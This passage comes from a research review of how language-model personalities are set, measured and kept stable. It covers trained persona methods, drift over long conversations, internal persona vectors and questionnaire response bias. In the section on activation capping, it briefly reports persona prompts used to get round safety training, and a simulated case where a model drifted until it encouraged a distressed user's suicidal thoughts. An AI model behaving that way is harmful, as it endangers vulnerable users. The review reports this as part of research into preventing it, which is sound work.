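A larger $\gamma$ gives the specialised copy more influence. Each of the 10,000 scenes has a high and a low reply for each of five traits, which makes 100,000 short dialogues.

The dialogues are only indirectly "human-grounded", as the researchers describe them, because no person wrote any of them. But the Facebook posts did contribute something. Li and colleagues trained a separate program to tell high scorers from low scorers, and it was right about 94% of the time on real posts it hadn't seen. It recognised the intended trait in 80% of posts by the specialised copies, but in only 59% of posts that GPT-4o mini completed when instructed to show the trait, where guessing would give about 50%. The program and the copies were trained on the same collection, which favours the copies. Even so, when GPT-4o mini is told to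 be conscientious, it doesn't seem to write much like conscientious people on Facebook.

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on the dialogues, both by imitation and by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The benefit on questionnaires was modest. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a plain instruction already gave an average BFI score of 5.0 for high trait levels and 1.6 for low ones. Training left the high score unchanged and lowered the low score to 1.3 or 1.4. Results with the 8-billion-parameter model were mixed.

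BIG5-CHAT counts scores closer to 1 and 5 as better, which is debatable, since hardly anyone scores 5.0 on a trait. A stronger argument for training is that it brought the correlations between traits closer to those in people, especially when the training was by imitation. But each dialogue in the dataset shows just one trait, at a high or low level, so the dataset by itself doesn't provide a way to set a trait's strength by degrees.

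### Setting five traits by number

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) represents each of five traits as a number between 0 and 100. A small network converts these numbers into 64 vectors, in the format the language model uses internally for words, and places them before the conversation. The vectors act as a prompt, although they don't correspond to real words, and training can adjust them continuously while the language model stays unchanged.

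The small network learns from two tasks. One is to reproduce about 46,000 replies, roughly 30,000 from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 from Reddit users with known Big Five scores. The other is to fill in the BFI and a 120-item IPIP-NEO as someone with the target profile would. Since nobody has a real respondent for every possible profile, the researchers calculate the answers. For a target $b$, the right answer on a five-point scale is

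$$a = \text{round}\left(1 + \frac{4b}{100}\right)$$

and for a reverse-keyed item it is 6 minus the unrounded value, then rounded. An extraversion target of 75 therefore calls for a 4 on "Is talkative" and a 2 on "Tends to be quiet".

The added vectors make the model's conversation less natural, so a second stage of training is meant to correct this. The model writes five candidate utterances for a random profile and topic. A larger model rates each one's naturalness from 0 to 100 and predicts the speaker's five scores. The reward is the naturalness rating minus the error in the predicted profile. An utterance rated 80 with a profile error of 30 gets a reward of 50, while one rated 70 with an error of 10 gets 60. DPO then trains a small add-on so that the language model prefers the best candidate to the worst.

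Cho and colleagues tested FATE-5 on three open models with two questionnaires they had excluded from training. Requested and measured scores correlated at .97 to .99. The typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 when the requested scores were only written into a prompt. A model that always scored 50 would be off by about 28.9 points. This comparison favours FATE-5, because the rival methods involved no training on questionnaires and one of the two test questionnaires is a revision of the BFI.

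In a harder test, two characters with random profiles talked for ten turns, and judges picked the one with more of a given trait. Human judges were right 78.7% of the time with FATE-5 and 73.3% with numbers in a prompt, but they rated the prompted dialogues as more natural (74.4 against 67.8). There were 984 ratings across five methods, about 200 each if evenly spread, so a five-point difference could easily be chance. Three AI judges found a wider gap on the same model, 75.3% against 63.7%.

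Removing the questionnaire task from training lowered the AI judges' accuracy on the conversations to 51.3%, no better than chance. Training on questionnaires had evidently taught the small network something it could use in dialogue. This connects self-report to other writing, but Cho and colleagues created the connection through training, and it may not exist in an ordinary chatbot.

### Where control weakens

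Free text generally matches the assigned trait levels less closely than questionnaire answers do, and some settings hardly show in it. The correlation of .99 on questionnaires and the 79% accuracy in conversation aren't directly comparable, though, because some pairs of characters had similar targets. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku answer questions about their preferences and opinions as characters with one trait set from 1 to 5. Eight people annotated 288 of the texts, and GPT-4o classified a larger set using the same instructions.

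The models conveyed openness well. Several wrote warm, cooperative characters even when the prompt asked for low agreeableness. Almost half of the texts about neuroticism contained no recognisable sign of the trait, and most models tended to write calm characters whatever score the prompt asked for. Middle levels also worked badly, because characters meant to be average usually drifted towards whichever extreme the model already tended to write.

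The neuroticism result calls for some caution because human annotators agreed least on this trait, and GPT-4o's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 1.77 points on a scale 4 points wide. Molchanova and colleagues also found that none of the four models consistently separated high from low levels of all five traits on the BFI questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues controlled GPT-4o far better with long lists of adjectives, so a short description of a trait may be too weak an instruction.

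Newer models may also have less trouble with neuroticism. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and its neurotic characters got the maximum neuroticism score in ordinary chat regardless of their style of speech. The researchers asked only for high levels, so they did not test low agreeableness.

### The effect of role and style

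Nagao and colleagues mainly wanted to know what else shapes the impression of a personality. They combined six personality settings (one trait set high, or none) with three roles (chat partner, electronics salesperson, customer) and three styles (emotional, rational, unspecified). They generated twenty ten-turn dialogues in English for each combination, 1,080 in all, and another 1,080 in Japanese. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the dialogues and scored each character on the Big Five. The table shows how much of the variation in the English scores each factor explained on its own.

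| Perceived trait | Assigned trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the style of speech mattered much more than the trait in the prompt. With no trait assigned, an emotional chat partner seemed more agreeable, less conscientious and less stable, and a rational one seemed more conscientious but less extraverted and less open. Giving a character a job had similar effects. Characters in the shop seemed less open than those in casual chat, and the salespeople closely resembled each other unless the prompt made them neurotic.

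These percentages depend on the conditions the researchers chose. GPT-5.2 may be so polite and orderly by default that telling it to be agreeable or conscientious changes little, and telling it to be careless might have had a larger effect. The ratings may also depend on the judge, Gemini. A second model, o3-mini, agreed closely with Gemini about neuroticism (a correlation of .90) but only moderately about agreeableness (.50), and Nagao and colleagues don't claim that people would perceive the same personalities. Still, a designer who tells a sales chatbot to be "open" may affect the personality it shows less than the sales task itself does. The pattern was broadly the same in Japanese.

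### Do simulated people vary like real ones?

A researcher who wants to simulate a population needs each character to be plausible, and also needs the whole group to vary as people do. The researcher can test this with digital twins, which are models given information about a real person and asked to answer as that person.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them answer a 60-item questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. Average errors were often respectable, but the models sometimes did as well without reading the posts. GPT-4's error for openness averaged 0.50 points on the five-point scale, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The model mostly guessed that people were open, and most people in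 this group were. On other traits too, the models tended to give answers closer to the middle for people with unusually high or low scores.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 reproduced both high and low scorers well on extraversion and neuroticism, but less evenly on the other traits. The small models still drifted towards average answers for either high or low scorers. All four models are old, and a current one would probably follow an explicit profile better.

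Giving a model more information about a person doesn't necessarily make its answers as varied as people's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them about personality. They compared the people and their twins on 164 new outcomes, and the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation on 154 of them. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only .20.

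Simulated answers can also vary by roughly the right amount for the wrong reason. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in a European survey and compared their answers to 15 questions about social and political attitudes. Among the real people, the profile (country, personal values and so on) accounted for 19% of the variance in answers. Among the simulated respondents, the profile produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The paper's figures imply a total variance of about 89% of the human level for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total is close to the human level, but too much of it comes from differences between profiles. Real people who share a profile disagree with each other far more than their simulated counterparts do. Running the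 same prompt again added only 12% of the variation that profiles leave unexplained in people.

Simulated characters can be too extreme in one study and too bland in another, possibly because the model writes the typical answer for the description it has. The typical answer is emphatic for "extroverted" and moderate for a long file of mixed facts.

The same thing seems to happen inside a personality test. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that richer information about a person improved the digital twins' Big Five answers, but that many items were tied more tightly to their trait in the twins than in people. When they reshaped the twins' answers to match the human distribution, the overall spread looked more human, but the answers to individual items matched the real people's answers less well.

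## Does a model show the same personality each time?

A personality profile such as "open, agreeable and calm" is of little use if it changes when someone reorders the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested this on a very large scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* and concluded that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. Other researchers have given similar questionnaires to similar models and called the results stable. The teams disagree mostly because they changed different things between runs and accepted different amounts of variation.

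### The PERSIST experiments

Tosato and colleagues call their set of tests PERSIST. They used 29 models, with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. Twenty-three took the main tests. The other six, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, were used only to compare reasoning modes, as were the Qwen 3 models from the main group in addition to their main tests. Each model answered the 44-item BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The instructions were to answer with a single digit from 1 to 5 and not to overthink it. The study produced more than two million answers.

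The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. Most of the tests used a temperature of zero, so random word choice had almost no effect.

| What the researchers changed | How they changed it | Effect on the spread of answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 250 random orders of the questions | Smaller in larger models, but still above 0.3 points in those with over 400 billion parameters |
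| Wording | 100 paraphrases of each question | More spread than reordering in models of 50 billion parameters or more, no clear difference in smaller ones |
| Persona | Buddhist monk, teacher, antisocial person, person with schizophrenia | Less for the monk and the teacher, more for schizophrenia, no clear change for the antisocial persona |
| Reasoning | The model writes out its thinking before it answers | More |
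| History | Earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, or don't | Less in large models, much more in small ones |
| Subject matter | Items rewritten to suit a language model | No clear change |

The order of the questions can affect the answers only because earlier questions and the model's answers to them stay in the conversation. Each new order puts different text before an item such as "Worries a lot", which is enough to change some answers. According to the paper's list, only one of the 23 models in the main tests (Llama 3.1 405B) has more than 400 billion parameters, so the result for the largest models is based on very little evidence.

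Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire's items because a program arguably can't sensibly rate itself on statements like "Is depressed, blue", which they changed to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied just as much, so the questionnaire's human subject matter isn't the main cause of the variation.

Only the schizophrenia persona clearly varied more than the assistant, although the paper's summary says that misaligned personas varied more. The researchers built the schizophrenia persona from psychiatric criteria, and a model playing someone with disordered thinking may be following its prompt when it answers inconsistently.

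The effect of reasoning surprised the researchers, who had thought it might make answers more consistent. They ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work badly at zero. A model that answers at once makes one random choice, the digit, while a model that reasons first may make hundreds, and an early one can change the rest of the reasoning. In most of the Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS models, the final digit also became more probable after reasoning. Each run therefore ended in a high-probability answer, but the answer sometimes differed between runs, which a user who sees only one run cannot notice.

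Keeping the conversation history made answers more consistent in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters and less consistent in the 19 smaller ones. The large models were probably matching their later answers to their earlier ones. If so, asking each question in a new conversation would remove some of their consistency. In a small model, one odd answer may lead to others.

### How much is 0.3 points?

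The answers are whole numbers, so a standard deviation of 0.3 comes from occasional differences of at least one point. For example, a model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. In 250 runs, that would be 225 answers of 4 and 25 of 5.

A trait score averages several such answers. If each of $k$ items has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, and the deviations of any two items correlate at $\rho$, the standard deviation of the trait score is

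$$\sigma_{\text{trait}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

The BFI has eight items for extraversion and nine for conscientiousness. If the items vary independently, $\rho$ is 0, and a $\sigma$ of 0.3 shrinks to 0.3/√8 = 0.11 for extraversion and 0.3/√9 = 0.10 for conscientiousness. If the deviations correlate at 0.4, both scores vary by about 0.21. The full 0.3 remains only if all the items move together. If a particular order makes the model agree more with everything, the reverse-keyed items cancel part of the shift. Raising all eight raw extraversion answers by 0.3 raises the score by only 0.075, because three of the items are reverse-keyed.

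People's scores also vary between tests. John and colleagues reported a correlation of .85 over three months. For a trait with a standard deviation of 0.8 across people, this implies an error of about 0.8 × √(1 − .85) = 0.31 in one person's score. So even in the worst case, an item variation of 0.3 leaves a model's trait scores about as steady as a person's. But this comparison favors the model, because only the order of the questions changed between its tests, while people were retested after three months.

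An instability of this size is therefore not serious for anyone who wants a model's average profile. It is more serious in a small model whose answers vary by a whole point, because the extraversion score would then have an error of 0.35 even if the items varied independently. It also matters to anyone who relies on single answers. Tosato and colleagues point out that rare departures from the average could do harm in a service with millions of conversations, and a user of a therapy chatbot sees individual replies, not averages. But variation in questionnaire answers may not carry over to replies to a distressed user, since a model's answers about itself may not match its actions.

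An average score can stay the same while the individual answers change. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), the answers to the neuroticism items differed between sessions, yet the score was 3.25 in several of them. The scale has eight items, so any answers that add up to 26 after reverse-scoring average 3.25. Different models also scored exactly 3.25, so an identical score does not prove an identical personality.

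### Why other studies find stable profiles

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is agreement between runs of the same prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. PERSIST is closer to a test of parallel-forms reliability.

In a later study, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5. The study was mostly a retest, in which each model took each questionnaire three times at each of several temperatures and nothing else changed. Scores on the BFI-2 and another broad personality test, the 16PF, were very stable, while scores for depression and anxiety varied the most. The researchers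 compare this to people, whose symptoms vary more than their traits do.

The prompt contained the entire questionnaire, so a model could make its answers consistent with each other. This probably made the profiles steadier, for the same reason that history helped the large models in PERSIST. The measure of variation also makes traits look more stable than symptoms. Fedorinina and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the average score, so scores of 70, 71 and 72 vary by 1.4%, while scores of 1, 2 and 3 vary by 50%. Models often score near zero on symptoms. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain the whole difference, and one of their results is hard to explain this way. The choice of questionnaire evidently affects how stable a model looks, since extraversion and neuroticism were among the less stable scores on an older test, the Eysenck Personality Inventory, although the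 BFI-2 covers both traits and was stable.

The findings of Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) are harder to reconcile with PERSIST. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, they varied the test even more and still judged the BFI reliable. They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders to make 2,500 versions of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across these versions, significantly lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 among people. They also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a newer version during that time.

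These results are less stable than those of the largest models in PERSIST. Huang and colleagues found a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 in whole trait scores, while Tosato and colleagues found just over 0.3 in single answers, which averaging would reduce. The two teams reached opposite conclusions because they used different standards. Huang and colleagues tested whether one model varies less than a group of different people, but even one person should vary far less than a group. A stricter test with the same figures is to divide the model's variance by the variance among people. For openness, this gives 0.3²/0.7², or 18%, which corresponds to a reliability of .82. For neuroticism, the reliability is .75. Both are a little below the .85 that people reach, and respectable for a test whose language varied. But the calculation assumes that models differ from each other as much as people do, and if they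 are more alike, the same variation makes them harder to tell apart.

About 3% of Huang and colleagues' results lay far from the rest. Nearly all of these came from Arabic or Chinese versions of the questionnaire with numbered answers where 1 meant "strongly agree". The model probably got the scale backwards, so its agreement was recorded as disagreement. Averaging over these runs would mix this error into the measure of personality.

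The earlier *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) tested seven models at two points in time and found that stability differed from model to model. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they tested different models, and PERSIST's results suggest that larger models answer more consistently. A stable profile does not prove that the model has an underlying trait, because a model that answers the same way whatever the item says would also look consistent. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines this problem.

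People's scores also respond somewhat to events, so it may be wrong to expect a model's scores to stay perfectly steady. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, first measured four models and two agent systems five times under neutral conditions and found almost no variation. Then they told the models, for example, that they were in a bar or had just lost their job, and asked them to take this into account. Divorce and job loss changed the scores most. The conscientiousness score of AutoGen, an agent system that ran on GPT-4o mini, fell by almost 20 points in several locations, on a scale with a maximum of 60, while GPT-4o mini on its own typically lost about 2. The same network's steadiness therefore depended on the software and instructions around it.

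### Drift in long conversations

A questionnaire given in a fresh chat can't show whether a character lasts through a long conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. ADHD has a standard questionnaire with one form for the person and another for an observer, though it isn't a Big Five trait. Each persona talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the persona filled in the form about itself and three other models filled in the observer form.

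On a scale of 0 to 36, the self-reports of the high-symptom personas rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. The fall was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Self-reports alone would not have revealed it. The observers were also language models. They agreed well with five psychologists about 20 short narratives, but agreed less with each other as the conversations went on.

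In a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), ratings again declined in unscripted conversations but hardly at all when scripted questions gave the persona something relevant to respond to. So the persona prompt can still be effective when the conversation no longer brings the trait out. A friendly chat with a partner who only listens, for example, may offer few occasions to be distracted or impatient.

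Much longer conversations seem to weaken the persona. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue off at ten points and measured the personality at each with a BFI interview. The characters' scores moved away from their known profiles and towards the scores of the same model without a persona. Word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default assistant also became 41% rarer overall.

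The drift was stronger when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself. Larger models also drifted, but less. The dialogues all fitted within the models' length limits, so the models could still read the persona prompt at the end. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), earlier researchers attribute the drift to attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs the preceding words, because the persona prompt gets a smaller share of it as the conversation grows. Few people will see as much drift as there was at the end of these dialogues, which were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

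The default assistant can drift too. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions of models working on software, some lasting hours. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point and put an unrelated question to the copy, so that the question couldn't affect the original. A model asked about its favourite programming language might say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but name Python and explain why after a long session. When 23 models continued one of these sessions, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a four-level scale of assistant-like behaviour than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

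This shift was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Parts of an unrelated session, or the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. The shift therefore looks more like a change of tone triggered by a certain kind of text than a gradual loss of character. One short exchange reminding the model of its role nearly always reversed it, although control tests suggest that other interruptions might work as well. The scale also counts a plain opinion about Python as a failure, though some users would not.

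Drift can also follow a pattern. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, their language settled into a pattern characteristic of that model, and repeats of selected debates ended with much the same pattern. Different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners towards its own style, which includes commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easily influenced. A model can thus have very reproducible habits in long conversations and still sound different with another partner.

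### What carries a persona inside the network

Researchers can also look for a persona in the network's internal activity. In 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for finding what they call persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A researcher prompts the model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, records the internal activity during the answers, averages it for each condition and subtracts:

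$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (6, 2) in extraverted answers and (2, 2) in introverted ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona vector, (4, 0), so only the first number matters for measuring the trait. A later answer that produces (5, 9) is near the extraverted end because 5 is closer to 6 than to 2. Real networks have thousands of these numbers, but the calculation is the same. Researchers can use the vector to monitor a trait during a conversation, or add a multiple of it to the activity to strengthen the trait.

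*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derived directions for the Big Five traits from questionnaire items. These directions also separated adjectives describing the high end of each trait from those describing the low end. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that they were less effective for changing a model's traits than for detecting them. It also cites a separate finding that the directions for different traits aren't independent, which may be one reason why prompts that change one trait often change others.

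Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for individual units that respond to personality traits. They gave several small models the 60 items of the BFI-2, asked which trait each item measured and found units that responded mainly to one trait. They then set the units for one trait to high activity and those for another to low activity. In the best cases, a simple program that read the trait from the model's internal activity switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers shifted by about 50% at most, sometimes towards a trait that nobody had intended, even though the intervention was very heavy, changing 30% of the units in a layer or in the model.

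These units show that a model has a concept of extraversion, not that it is extraverted. The task was to classify statements, and a model needs the concept to play either an introvert or an extravert. The result therefore fits the view of personality as a role, and doesn't identify any part of the network that stores the default assistant's own traits.

Lu and colleagues' work on the default assistant offers more evidence about drift, because they tracked the models' internal activity through whole conversations. The user's latest message largely predicted how assistant-like the next reply would be, but it explained only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the one before. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models in the assistant's region. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a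 particular literary voice moved them out of it.

This can explain why drift goes in opposite directions in different studies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters drifted towards the default assistant, and drifted faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans, which are tasks for an assistant. In Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, the model drifted away from the default assistant because the messages were better suited to a confidant. In both cases, the recent conversation seems to have influenced the model more than the character set by the developer or the prompt. The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied fit this explanation less well, since Lu and colleagues saw little drift in conversations about code. But Lu and colleagues' chats were short and simulated, and the two teams measured different things.

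*Many Are My Names* (2026) splits a model's internal activity into simpler components and finds some that move the model from the assistant towards role-play. Related components that are active when the model writes stories also move it towards role-play. Playing a persona and writing fiction may therefore rely partly on the same internal processes, as one would expect from Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play.

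Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift, with a method they call activation capping. It measures how far the activity $h$ lies along the assistant's direction $v$, and corrects it only if it falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the threshold is 5 and $v$ has length 1, the method adds 2 units in the assistant's direction when the reading is 3 and does nothing when it is 6. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful replies to prompts that use a persona to get round safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping lessened this.

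However, capping keeps a model close to the default assistant, rather than to a character its designer chose. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the roles least like the assistant, so capping would presumably pull a chatbot sold as a melancholy poet out of character.

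## Do human personality questionnaires measure anything in a model?

A model that answers 4 to every item will produce the same profile each time it takes the test, but that profile reflects a habit of answering rather than a trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people to measure how much of a questionnaire score comes from such habits. They concluded that response bias accounts for most of the differences between models. Their evidence is strong, but it concerns default assistants, and the results for personas are quite different.

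### Separating a trait from a bias

Meyer and colleagues treat an answer as the sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement raises the trait score, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is positive if the respondent leans towards the top of the scale and negative if they lean towards the bottom. The last term is noise.

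A high trait level raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a bias moves both in the same direction. A researcher can therefore estimate the two separately from the average raw answers to forward-keyed items ($\bar{R}_f$) and reverse-keyed items ($\bar{R}_r$):

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

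The table applies these formulas to three imaginary respondents who take an extraversion test.

| Respondent | Answer to forward-keyed items | Answer to reverse-keyed items | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score from forward-keyed items only | Score from reverse-keyed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Person with a trait of 4 and no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
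| Person with a trait of 3.5 and a slight bias | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

All three score 4 and look equally extraverted on a test with only forward-keyed items. If all the items are reverse-keyed instead, the first person still scores 4, but the model scores 2 and looks introverted. The model's trait estimate of 3 is the midpoint because its answers contain no information about extraversion.

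The formulas can't detect social desirability bias because it pushes answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, just as a trait does. A low bias estimate therefore doesn't mean that a self-report is truthful.

### Differences between models and between people

All 56 models were post-trained. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meyer and colleagues gave them the 300-item IPIP-NEO without a persona prompt, at a temperature of zero. They put each item in a new chat so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Each model counted as one respondent. The human answers came from an existing archive.

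The researchers then looked at how the two averages vary together across respondents. In their measurement model, the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(\bar{R}_f, \bar{R}_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias and $\sigma_\theta^2$ the variance of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items will agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive.

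| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

People who agree that they worry about things usually deny that they keep their cool. Models that agreed more with the first kind of statement tended to agree more with the second as well. The share of the variation that comes from bias, meaning a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content, is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between agreement with the two kinds of statement. For neuroticism, this gives (1 + .68)/2 = 84% for models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% for people. Across all five traits, the share was 81 to 90% for models and 9 to 16% for people.

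Five models gave every item the same number. Excluding them lowered the correlations only to between +.55 and +.74, so these models don't explain the result.

These percentages describe the differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's answers. If every company trained its model to exactly the same level of calm, the trait variance would be zero and bias would explain 100% of the remaining differences, even if that bias were tiny. In this panel the bias was substantial, but the models also differed little in their trait estimates, and both facts contribute to the 84%. The sample matters too, because half of the models had at most about 7.5 billion parameters, and few people use models that small as their main assistant.

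Bias was somewhat weaker in more capable models. Among the open models, larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and bias was between −.14 and −.25 and not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was the same as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues still conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, but they compare the models with the average human. That seems too strict, because averaging over thousands of people cancels out biases in opposite directions. With only ten proprietary models, the safest conclusion is that the bias is smaller in the best models but still present.

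The cause is unknown. The models in this panel leaned in both directions, whereas sycophancy, the tendency of post-trained models to agree with users, would push them all towards "agree". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same split on yes/no logic questions, with some current models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". It also suggests that researchers can often remove such a bias by measuring it separately and correcting for it.

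### Why high internal consistency can mislead

Cronbach's alpha rises whenever a questionnaire's items vary together, and a bias can make them do so. A high alpha therefore doesn't prove that a questionnaire works on models, though researchers have often taken it as a sign that it does.

Suppose models with identical traits take a ten-item scale. Their biases have a variance of 1, as does the noise in each answer, so raw answers to any two items correlate at .5. If all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is .91, which looks like excellent reliability. If five of the items are reverse-keyed and the same models take the scale, the bias cancels out of the total score and alpha falls to −1.11.

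Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. The share of reverse-keyed items in these 29 tests ranged from none to half. In models, the average correlation between items fell as this share rose, and the relationship was almost perfect (r = −.95). Alpha was between .85 and .96 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, and around zero or negative on balanced tests. In people, the relationship was much weaker (r = −.41), and balanced tests remained consistent.

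The pattern held across ten variations in how the researchers asked the questions. It also appeared in behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a model may choose the option labelled "B" whatever it pays. So replacing a questionnaire with a choice task does not by itself solve the problem. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out items with negations, which are common in reversed items and which models sometimes handle badly.

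The choice of items can determine a model's profile. When the researchers scored the same model separately on its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers, the two profiles often differed, and the difference was clear even for models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. Someone could therefore make a model appear highly extraverted, or highly cautious, by picking items with the right keying.

Scoring mistakes can also create an apparent bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models as survey respondents, corrects an earlier analysis in which answers to reverse-keyed items had been reversed for humans but not for models. The earlier analysis also used an index that rose when a model answered consistently. After the corrections, the apparent shift towards agreement in GPT-5.4 mini fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.21. The 56-model study avoids the reversal error because its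 main test uses raw answers for both models and people.

### Do the five traits separate?

The items of a Big Five questionnaire should also fall into five groups. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain why answers to certain items vary together.

The first thorough attempts to reproduce the five groups of items with models failed. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 fill in the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different personas, and the groups didn't appear in any model's answers. Alpha was still respectable, at .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2 when the earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Sühr and colleagues argued that these values were meaningless because the answers lacked the structure that alpha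 requires.

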